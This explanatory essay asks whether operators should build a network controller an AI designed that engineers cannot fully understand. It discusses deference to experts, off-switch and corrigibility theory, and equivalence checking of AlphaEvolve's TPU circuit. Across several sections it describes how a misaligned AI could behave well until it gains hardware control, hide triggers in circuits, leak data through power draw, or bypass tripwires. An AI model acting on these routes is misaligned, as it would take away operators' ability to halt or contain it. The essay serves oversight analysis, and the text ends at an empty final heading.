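# Adopting hardware and containment changes that an AI requests and humans do not understand

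## The request, and what trusting it would mean

An AI system may one day ask its operators to change the chips it runs on or the barriers that contain it, for reasons that no human can follow. Whether to grant such a request is a problem in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It involves an old philosophical question, how a layperson can reasonably rely on an expert, and a newer engineering question, how people can keep control of a machine that may be more capable than they are.

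Suppose a company runs such a system on several thousand chips in a data center. A network controller, the device that decides which machines may exchange data, stands between those chips and the outside world. It blocks the system's traffic to the internet and carries the operators' command to halt the chips. The system sends the operators a design for a new controller, with a forty-page justification. It writes that the new design will strengthen containment because the current controller has a flaw that could let data leak out. The company's engineers understand the opening but cannot follow the argument once it turns to the timing of signals across the whole network, so they cannot tell whether the rest is right.

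Hardware access is the ability to alter the physical machines a system runs on or controls, or to have others alter them. The system in the example cannot physically alter machines itself, but it has hardware access if the operators build what it designs. Containment is the set of barriers that limit what a system can reach, such as isolated machines and blocked networks. Shutdown is stopping a system by human decision, through any mechanism. The controller is used for both containment and shutdown, so the operators could lose both through one bad design. An overseer is whoever must judge the request, whether a person, a group or a weaker AI.

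Understanding a change means being able to say why it works and what else it will do. Verification establishes only that the change has a stated property, so it can succeed without understanding. An engineer could test the new controller on each of the 65,536 port numbers that network traffic uses and confirm that it rejects them all, without knowing how the circuit does so. The engineer verifies the change against a specification, which is an exact statement of what the change must and must not do. If the specification covers only the ports, verification will not check the halt command.

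### The same words from either system

The request alone can't show whether the system that sent it is well-meaning or misaligned, that is, pursuing aims that differ from those its developers or users intend. A well-meaning system that had found a real leak would send the design, the claim and the forty pages. A misaligned system could send exactly the same, since a request that looks honest is the most likely to succeed. If both kinds of system are equally likely to send a given message, receiving it doesn't change the odds of which kind sent it.

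Watching how the system behaves gives only limited evidence of its aims. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studied systems that can detect, even unreliably, that they are being evaluated. Under stated assumptions, no finite set of tests can uniquely identify such a system's aims, because systems with different aims can behave identically in everything the testers see and differently elsewhere. To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply when the prompt openly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. Tests still catch violations, but a clean result establishes only that the system complied under test.

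The operators can go wrong by approving a harmful change or by refusing a good one. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes these mistakes in general terms as blind deference, which takes on a system's hidden errors, and irrational scepticism, which rejects better judgments in favor of worse ones. If the operators install a controller that lets the system's traffic out or drops the halt command, they may never be able to correct the mistake, because they would need the old controller to do so. If they refuse a sound controller, the leak remains, and another system or an outside attacker may find it. A rule of refusing every change that engineers cannot understand would also block the safety improvements among those changes, and that loss grows as systems become more capable.

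Wrongly approving the change and wrongly refusing it are unlikely to do equal harm. Let p be the probability that the change is harmful, H the harm from approving it if it is, and B the benefit from approving it if it is good. Approval is better than refusal on average only when pH < (1 − p)B, or p < B/(B + H). If H is a thousand times B, the overseers would need to be about 99.9 percent sure that the change is safe. The thousand is only an illustration, and delay also does harm if someone is already using the leak. Still, operators who refuse can usually change their minds next month, which may not be possible after they approve.

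Their decision involves three separate questions: whether the change does what the system claims, whether it does anything else, and what the system intends. The new controller might close the leak as promised but also open a path out whenever it receives one particular sequence of data. Such a sequence is a hidden trigger, a rare input or condition that makes a design behave differently from how it behaves in tests. An engineer who tested only the claimed function would approve this controller. Ruling out side effects is harder, because the specification has to list in advance what the controller must not do. Even if checking a design is generally easier than producing one, engineers cannot check for behavior that no one has thought of. Knowing the system's intent would not settle the other two questions, because a well-intentioned system can be wrong about signal timing, and a misaligned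 one can supply a faultless controller to gain trust for a later request.

### Relying on experts nobody can check

Every day, people accept advice they cannot check from doctors, mechanics and auditors. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that this can be rational. A layperson who has no evidence for a claim can still have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it, and Hardwig held that the layperson's own belief is then rational. This is an odd sort of reason, because learning that the expert has evidence shows only that the expert knows the subject and does not strengthen the case for the claim itself.

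Hardwig argues that deferring to an expert can be rational even in the hardest case, where a person has not done the expert's inquiry, might never be able to learn to do it, cannot judge the merits of the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Otherwise, a very large share of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and that share would grow as the society learned more. On this view, rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Experts also defer to one another. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting data and the collaboration measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained.

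The engineers with their forty pages are in B's position, but two parts of Hardwig's account fit them badly. A chain of appeals to authority must end in someone who has the evidence. In the physics collaboration it ends in people. Their colleagues can question them, and a rival group can improve on their experiment. For the controller, it ends in the system that made the request. Hardwig also allowed that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer if an expert turns out to have a stake in the outcome, to be lying, or to be covering for peers. Such doubts count for more with laypeople than among equals, because equals can test a biased colleague's arguments on their merits. The engineers cannot test the system's arguments this way, so a doubt about its good faith counts as much for them as for any layperson.

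### Goldman's five grounds

Hardwig described the layperson's trust as blind. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this too bleak, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have other grounds for thinking those reasons are good. Goldman listed five sources of such evidence: the arguments offered, agreement among experts, appraisal by other experts, interests and biases, and track record. He was considering a novice who must choose between two rival experts. The operators are at a disadvantage because they have only one requester and no rival to compare it with.

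A novice who cannot judge an expert's premises can still judge how the expert argues. An expert who answers every objection, while the opponent does not, probably knows more. Goldman warned against reading too much into quick, polished replies, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give. A language model gives them whether it is right or wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people on hard exam problems that most could not solve, showing them an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Adding an explanation in favor of the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 61 to 75 percent and, by the study's figures, acceptance of wrong ones from about 53 to 58 percent. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer cut acceptance of wrong ones to about 47 percent. These differences are rough,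 with 25 people in each group, but they suggest that the operators should also ask for the case against the controller, though a misaligned system could choose which weaknesses to admit.

Agreement among experts is worth something only if the experts do not simply follow one another. Goldman showed this with probabilities. Suppose expert X believes a claim H and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds on H by this ratio:

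P(Y agrees, given that X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X believes H and H is false)

For a disciple who repeats whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, and the second opinion adds nothing. AI systems make many of the same mistakes, though they do not simply repeat one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By a standard formula, k votes with average correlation r are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, or about 2.2 here. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Unanimous independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong.

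Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. They used each model's internal activity to infer whether it accepted each of a set of claims. Pairing models across families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of inference, and raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. The errors were unintended, and nobody had built the models to agree.

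Other experts can also appraise the expert directly, or through degrees and licenses. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty support such credentials for human specialists. No comparable institutions yet vouch for an AI's design of its own containment, and another AI is a poor substitute. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrate more accurate ones, because a judge cannot credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong. A weaker model might therefore underrate the new controller, while a stronger one might overrate it, especially if it is closely related to the model making the request.

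An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange notes that AI systems work without social or economic pressures, which could give them fewer conflicts of interest than human authorities. That is a poor assumption to rely on for the controller, because the system is giving advice about its own confinement, it may have reasons to resist shutdown, and the operators have no funding statement to check.

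Goldman thought that track record might be the novice's best evidence. A claim that only an expert can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. For example, someone may predict an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, long before that date, and anyone in the streets there that day will be able to see whether the sun goes dark. A person who knows nothing about air conditioners can likewise see that the room gets cold after a repairer works on one. Repeated success is hard to attribute to luck.

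Operators rarely get a clear chance to check whether a containment change is safe. A controller with a hidden trigger could run for years exactly as a sound one would, and its first visible failure might be a catastrophic one. A misaligned AI would also have good reason to be right about small things until a large one came up. People may also be too quick to trust an AI because of its track record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a helpful track record made AI advisers more persuasive but had no such effect for human advisers.

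Part of the request might still be testable, as in the air-conditioner case. Marchal and colleagues want AI agents to state the conditions under which their conclusions would no longer hold. The operators could ask the system for a measurement that their own engineers could make and that would show whether the present controller leaks. If it confirmed the leak, the operators would still not know the side effects of the new design. Lange wants users to treat an AI's verdict as one reason among others, and not to defer to it on questions outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable. By that rule, a strong record in writing software would not justify deferring to the system about the controller.

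### When few people understand the important domains

A company can spend weeks puzzling over one strange request, but in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk at an alignment workshop, Christiano (2023) described a world in which such requests would be routine. AI systems design and run warehouses, factories and data centers and write most of the code, and very few humans understand the domains that matter most. Christiano did not consider this bad in itself, since most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody arranged it sensibly. But in the later world, "there is no human who knows what's going on really".

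People in that position would increasingly do what the AI proposes, see what happens and train it accordingly. This is a sensible way to run a warehouse but suits a network controller much less well, because one possible result is that the operators can no longer see what happened. Christiano gave a similar example, in which a system replaces the program people use to log in to a server remotely, so that anyone investigating from a distance is unlikely to notice that something has gone wrong.

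Other AI systems would do most of the monitoring, so trusting the requester would mean trusting the monitors. Christiano's hopeful version of the future also has good AI systems keeping bad ones in check. The arrangement fails if the most capable systems share the same fault, because each may behave well only while it expects the others to stop it from misbehaving. Christiano called the conclusions speculative and put the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent.

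## Why a system with hardware access might disable its off switch

The worst controller the operators could approve is one that stops them from ever halting the system again. A system could have reason to propose such a controller even if nobody built it to be hostile. The usual argument starts from ordinary goals and has four premises:

1. A system will usually achieve more of almost any goal if it stays in operation.
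2. A capable system whose aims conflict with its operators' may behave well until resistance would succeed.
3. Shutdown and containment work against such a system because they rest on hardware that it does not control.
4. A hardware change that the operators approve can remove that condition.

If all this is true, a misaligned system could behave perfectly until the operators had installed its design, and then keep running when they tried to stop it. This explains why a system might resist shutdown and how it could get the chance, but not how likely that is.

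*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) lists self-protection among the "drives" of advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. A system can have this tendency without a survival instinct. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it has been switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the more general point that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

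*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that pursues one goal and learns that its programmers meant to give it another. Letting them correct it would be a bad outcome by the standard of its present goal, so it has reason to act as though it had the intended goal until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

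### What a tripwire depends on

One proposed safeguard is a tripwire, a monitor that shuts a system down if it appears to behave dangerously. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) points out that tripwires would be ineffective against an advanced system with full control over its hardware, because the system could bypass or remove them. A tripwire has to take a reading, compare it with a limit and send a shutdown signal. A system that controls the hardware can falsify the reading, change the limit or disconnect the signal. Isolating the machines from the internet does not solve this, because the system could still modify the monitors and the hardware.

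Babcock and colleagues recommend security boundaries inside the container to keep the system from disabling its tripwires or learning what they are. The request for a new controller would weaken both protections. The system can hardly design a replacement without knowing how the current controller works, and if the operators build the design, part of the boundary will be the system's own work, so the system would not have to break through it.

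Babcock and colleagues also want several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one does not defeat them all. This limits what one approved change can do. If the data center has a circuit breaker that the system neither designed nor can reach, the operators can still cut the power after installing a bad controller. But the breaker helps only if they notice that something is wrong, and cutting the power won't stop copies that have already left through the network. Babcock and colleagues expected security engineering to reduce the risk of escape substantially, though a mathematical proof shows that no general procedure can decide whether a program is safely contained.

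### The off-switch game

Even a system that wanted only what was best for its operators might have reason to bypass them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a model with one human and one robot to work out when this is so. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how much its plan is worth to them. It can carry out the plan at once, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling the human the plan and waiting for them to either allow it or switch the robot off.

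Suppose a robot's plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the plan if it is bad. The robot gains from the off switch because the human's decision carries information about whether the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, when the human judges perfectly, the robot never gains by disabling the switch, and it loses by doing so if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

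Now suppose the human misjudges with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. A good plan then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

When e is above 0.4, deferring is worth less than 2, and even a well-meaning robot expects to do better by not asking. For overseers who do not understand a request, e is likely to be in this range. If they toss a coin, e is 0.5 and deferring is worth 1. If they refuse everything they can't follow, deferring is worth 0, because no plan goes ahead.

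The surer a robot is of its plan, the more reliable a human must be for the robot to have reason to defer. If the plan has a probability p, greater than one half, of being good, and it gains 10 if good and loses 10 if bad, then acting is worth 20p − 10. Deferring to a human who misjudges plans with probability e is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is therefore better only when e < 1 − p, which means the human has to be wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is 99 percent sure has reason to defer only to people who err less than 1 percent of the time. As systems become more capable, they may be justifiably sure more often, while their requests become harder to judge.

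Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be reckless, because a toddler could hardly judge the driving. Their model of human error is more favorable to people than a fixed error rate e, because it assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. That assumption may suit familiar choices, but engineers who can't follow an argument about signal timing won't understand it any better when the stakes are higher.

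Making the robot less sure of itself helps only up to a point. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its switch alone. Uncertainty is not sufficient, however, because the robot in the worked example assigns a 40 percent chance to its plan being bad and still does not leave its switch alone. Soares and colleagues raised another doubt by imagining a system that has to maximize people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. Such a system would have reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

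Unlike the robot in the game, which can bypass the human from the start, the system behind the network controller has to ask the engineers, even if their judgment is poor. If it obtains a controller that it can override, it can act without asking in every later decision. In the game's model, this would be good for the operators if the system shares their goals and has estimated p and e correctly, but they have no good way to check either condition.

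### When each side knows something different

The human in the off-switch game knows what the plan is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the human perfectly rational but gave each side only some of the facts. In their example, a person wants to delete some files with an AI's help. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

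| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person reasons correctly in this example but lacks a fact. Requiring the AI to always ask would lower the average payoff by 0.75, which people might reasonably accept if they were unsure of the AI's goals.

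Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer, at no loss, to a human who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer to a human who knows only what the AI already knows. Between these extremes, telling the human more, or allowing the two a limited exchange of messages, can change the best joint policy to one in which the AI defers less.

If the AI could pass on everything it knew, the human could make every decision and the results would be no worse. The forty-page justification is meant to pass on that knowledge, but the engineers can take in only part of it. These results also assume a single decision, human feedback that takes no time or resources, and goals that both sides share, but the operators can't take shared goals for granted.

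### Designing a system that accepts correction

Designers might instead try to build a system that leaves its off switch alone even when its overseers have poor judgment. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' corrections despite default incentives to resist them. Such a system tolerates or assists shutdown, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. When it modifies itself or builds other systems, it preserves the programmers' ability to make corrections. A corrigible system that designed a network controller would therefore make sure the halt command still worked.

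Soares and colleagues tried to write down a goal that would produce such behavior for a single shutdown button. Simply rewarding the system for stopping when someone presses the button doesn't work. If the reward is too low, the system gains by preventing the press. If it is too high, the system gains by causing one, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to make people press it. A method called utility indifference tries to balance the two cases. The system scores its actions by its normal goal, U_N, if nobody presses the button, and by a shutdown goal, U_S, plus a correction f if somebody does:

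f = E[U_N, if nobody presses] − E[U_S, if somebody presses]

E is the value the system expects, given its chosen action. The correction makes this value the same whether or not the off switch is pressed, so the system will not give up any expected value to make a press more or less likely.

Unfortunately, the system will also give up none of its normal goal to keep the button working. Suppose one controller design keeps the halt command and scores 99 on the normal goal, while another omits it and scores 100. Omitting the command is terrible by the shutdown goal, but the correction term f cancels that penalty exactly. Whether or not anyone presses the button, the first design is worth 99 to the system and the second is worth 100, so it proposes the second. Soares and colleagues proved that the system makes the same choice however small the gain and however great the damage to shutdown. As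 such a system acquired more hardware, it would not accept "even the slightest inconvenience" to preserve its shutdown behavior.

The operators could therefore lose their off switch even if the system has no interest in surviving and hides nothing. The forty pages would contain no signs of ill will for engineers to find. A system told to preserve shutdown above all else might instead waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still stop.

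*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, which need not maximize an expected score. By the first theorem, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers it to be pressed will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of better outcomes, and has consistent preferences that do not depend on what other options are available. It also assumes that the agent loses nothing by tampering with the button and doesn't mind tampering in itself.

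This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer, whether its run is short or long. If each run can yield from zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. For example, if it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four, it must prefer a long run with five facts to that short run. The theorem again assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, and also that the agent can compare any two outcomes, even if only to rate them equal.

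According to the third theorem, more patient agents will give up more to prevent a shutdown. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first will give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown before the second step. The theorem keeps the assumptions of the second and adds that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when shutdown comes. A system patient enough to spend months on a controller might also accept months of lower output to keep running afterward.

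Designers can be sure that an agent won't tamper with its button only if the agent violates at least one of these assumptions. Thornley found none that a useful agent could clearly violate in a way that would keep it safe. The obvious approach is to train the agent to dislike tampering, but developers could not tell whether it had learned a general aversion or only to avoid the kinds of tampering that came up in training. A system that had learned not to block a button might not treat designing a new controller as tampering.

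Other proposals give the system unusual preferences about shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained in small grid worlds to be neutral between longer and shorter runs. These agents have less reason to resist shutdown, but they choose the length of a run at random even when a longer one would let them collect far more coins. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a system the goal of being shut down. Such a system would turn itself off if it gained control of its own controller, but if it couldn't reach the switch, it might cause harm to make people press it, as Soares and colleagues had warned.

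### Whether AI systems seek to preserve themselves

The argument that ordinary goals give a system reason to avoid shutdown may prove less than it seems to. Thorstad points out that a system can have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that staying in operation may serve one goal at the expense of another. Thornley's first theorem also doesn't account for the request to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something foul than not, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a shutdown request could give a system new evidence that continuing would do harm, and a system that cared about people's wishes would have a reason not to defy them.

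This is a good objection to the claim that nearly every capable system will resist shutdown, but it should not reassure the operators much. It works only if the system cares about their wishes, which they can't infer from its request. Thorstad also argues mainly against a stronger claim, that systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad does not expect critics to deny that, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. A single such system could disable its off switch if it were designing its own controller.

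Some researchers have tried to prove that resistance is likely by counting possible goals. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the situations a system met in training. For each such goal that favors shutdown in a new situation, they could then construct many others that favor avoiding it. Thorstad replies that training carries over to new cases, if imperfectly. Someone who has learned not to steal will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one before and could do many things with it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues, against earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, that what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favor is weak evidence of how the agent itself will behave.

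Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject the idea that present systems might go rogue. They describe language models as "plot extenders" that continue a story begun by earlier text and cannot question it. They also think the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because it combines an all-powerful general intelligence with an inability to notice when carrying out a command literally has become absurd. They argue that a truly general intelligence would stop and clarify the command. They accept that AI poses other risks.

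A system intelligent enough to realize that its programmers intended something else could still fail to adopt their intention as a goal, as Soares and colleagues point out. Thornley's argument applies to any system that acts as if it wants things, whether or not it really does. A game-playing program, for example, acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent. Similarly, a language model that was only continuing a story about an AI outwitting its keepers could design a controller with no working halt command.

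On Archer and Suhendra's account, patient scheming is less likely, because a system that only follows the story in front of it may not keep a hidden purpose through months of design and manufacture. This is less reassuring for hardware, because a system can hide a trigger in a circuit in one session, and the trigger stays there even if the system does not keep the purpose. Babcock and colleagues suggest that the theory of drives, even if false, may serve as an upper bound on how hard containment could be.

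*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that simple failure to stop was uncommon. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and gave seven models a way to check that the requests were genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of tasks, 1.4 percent on another and 3.6 percent on a third. Any reasons they gave were mostly about the task or whether the request was genuine, but a model's stated reasons may not be its actual motives.

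Putting the task first fits equally well with Archer and Suhendra's description of a model carrying on with its story and with Omohundro's theory, in which a system stays on to finish its work. In these trials, the model itself decided whether to stop. The operators' current controller can halt the chips whatever the model decides, and they would lose that protection if they installed a design without it.

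## An AI-proposed circuit in Google's chips

Google has already adopted a circuit change proposed by AlphaEvolve, an AI system that uses language models to improve computer code. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that helps multiply matrices. After the change passed checks that the circuit still worked correctly, Google included it in an upcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its chip for AI work. AlphaEvolve's ideas come from the Gemini models, which Google trains on TPUs, so this was a mild form of hardware access.

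*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. Engineers describe a circuit in Verilog, a language for specifying hardware, and then spend months rewriting the description by hand to save power and space. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to do this for a circuit that people had already optimized heavily, without changing what it computed. TPU designers confirmed that the result, "a simple code rewrite", was correct. It probably helped that they could read the change in the language they normally use.

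Ordinary synthesis tools, the programs that turn Verilog into a network of logic gates, independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the finished chip would probably have lacked those bits even without AlphaEvolve. Such tools already make large changes that no engineer wrote. *EvolVE* (2026), which describes another system for evolving Verilog with language models, notes that commercial synthesis tools may pick a different structure for the arithmetic depending on how fast the chip has to run.

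The first TPU illustrates what an unnecessary bit might be. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) describes its matrix unit, which produced 16-bit products and summed 256 of them at a time. If each product comes from two unsigned 8-bit numbers, the largest possible sum is 256 × 255 × 255 = 16,646,400, which fits in 24 bits. The top eight bits of a 32-bit adder's output would then always be zero, so a designer could remove them without changing any sum. But anyone who later used the narrower adder for 512 products could get wrong answers, because those sums can need 25 bits.

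Google's actual change may be quite different. The company has not published the circuit, the size of the saving, the name of the TPU or the verification methods, so outsiders can't judge how hard the change was to spot or how strict the checks were.

In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it into its next-generation TPUs. Google has not said whether this is the 2025 circuit. Dean may have meant another one, since the 2025 circuit was a simple rewrite that standard tools also found, which hardly fits his description. Engineers can also find a design counterintuitive at first and then work out exactly why it is right. Neither account shows that Google adopted a circuit its designers did not understand. They may have more AI-proposed circuits to judge now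 that AlphaEvolve is a regular tool in TPU design.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, with markers around the parts it may change, and an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
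3. A language model replies with an edit, which gives the lines to replace and the new lines.
4. The evaluation function runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

The database favors high-scoring programs but keeps some variety, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a version in which only the best correct programs go back into the database. Engineers can also set tests of increasing difficulty, so that weak candidates drop out early and use little computing time.

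A candidate can survive this process without anyone understanding it, as long as it scores well. The search can change anything that the scores don't measure. If the TPU engineers had scored only area and power, an empty circuit would have scored best, because it uses neither.

Specifying everything a solution must satisfy can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead it to valid solutions. The TPU engineers had an easier task because the existing circuit already gave the right answer for every input, so it could serve as most of the specification.

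In some other uses of AlphaEvolve, Google limited the harm a bad proposal could do. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that helps decide which machine in a data center should take the next job, and Google says the formula recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources on average. The formula only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a poor formula might waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. Google also preferred the formula to a neural network because engineers could read and debug the formula. When AlphaEvolve sped up low-level code used in language models, Google compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

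The data center's operators could use the scheduler's arrangement for part of the request, letting the system choose only the order in which the controller handles permitted messages. The internet block and the halt command would stay outside the system's control. A misaligned system could still encode information in the message order, but it could not remove the halt command.

### Comparing every output

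Google has not named the method it used to check the circuit, but formal equivalence checking suits this kind of change. It tries to prove that two circuits give the same outputs for every possible input. For circuits without memory, it works as follows:

1. Engineers feed the same inputs to the old circuit and the new one.
2. They compare each output bit of the old circuit with the matching bit of the new one, using a gate that gives 1 if the bits differ.
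3. They combine these results into a single signal, which is 1 if any pair of bits differs.
4. They ask a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions, to find an input that makes the signal 1.

If the solver finds an input for which the two circuits give different outputs, engineers can confirm the difference by running both on it. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. If it runs out of time, the engineers still don't know whether the circuits are equivalent.

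Suppose an old circuit outputs 1 when a and b are both 1, or when a is 1 and b is 0. A new circuit outputs a. When a is 0, both circuits output 0. When a is 1, both output 1, whether b is 1 or 0. The two circuits therefore give the same output for every input. A solver carries out the same kind of reasoning for circuits with thousands of gates, which have too many cases for any engineer to follow.

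A computer can check a small circuit without a solver by trying every possible input. A multiplier for two 8-bit numbers has 2^16 = 65,536 possible input pairs, so this is almost instant. A 32-bit multiplier has 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

Random testing is a poor substitute for an equivalence proof if the designer may be hostile. A 32-bit multiplier could have a hidden trigger that makes it give a wrong product for exactly one pair of numbers. A trillion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 million chance of including that pair. A completed equivalence proof covers every pair and doesn't depend on trusting the designer, so it would expose the trigger whether it came from an honest mistake, a malicious engineer or a misaligned AI.

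The operators do have to trust the solver. It can serve as a trusted checker, which is a tool or procedure that the requesting system did not write and whose results the overseers accept. Some solvers also produce a record of their reasoning that a much smaller program can check, as proof checkers do for mathematicians.

Proofs about multipliers can take a long time. *CircuitsDNA* (2026) used an evolutionary search to find smaller arithmetic circuits and checked candidates with a solver. At 16 bits, the solver alone could not approve any candidate within half a second, though it could settle them given more time. A search that produces many thousands of candidates may have to use quicker tests along the way and run the full proof only on its final choice.

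Circuits with memory are even harder to compare, because their output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. The solver must show that the two circuits produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. A network controller has memory, and a sequence of data that opens a path out of containment might be very long.

### Effects outside the proof

An equivalence proof of this kind does not cover how long signals take to pass through a circuit. A new multiplier could compute every product correctly but deliver some too late for the next part of the chip to use. Engineers have other tools for checking timing within a chip, but the operators would need something broader, since the argument they cannot follow concerns signal timing across their whole network.

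Circuits with identical outputs can also differ in how much power they draw, how hot they get and what electromagnetic signals they give off. Lower power draw is the purpose of the change, but a misaligned designer could use these differences to send information. A controller might block every forbidden message but vary its power draw in a pattern that revealed secret data to anyone measuring it. The proof would not detect this, because the outputs would match the old controller's exactly.

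AlphaEvolve had to preserve what the old TPU circuit computed. The operators want a controller that stops a leak, so an equivalence check would flag the repair as a difference. They could permit differences for the messages involved in the leak and require identical behavior for everything else, including the halt command. This would be a strong check if they knew exactly which messages leaked, but they might have to rely on the system for that information. The new controller would also retain any other faults in the old one.

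If the AI requests an entirely new function, there is no old circuit to compare the design with, but a solver can still check it against a stated property. *CircuitsDNA* did this for multipliers that trade some accuracy for a smaller circuit. Their largest error had to stay within set limits, but they did not have to match an exact multiplier. The operators could similarly try to prove that the chips always receive the halt signal within a certain number of clock cycles, whatever else the new controller does. They would have to think of each property themselves, whereas comparing a design with an old circuit checks thousands of details that nobody has to write down.

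### From the design to the finished chip

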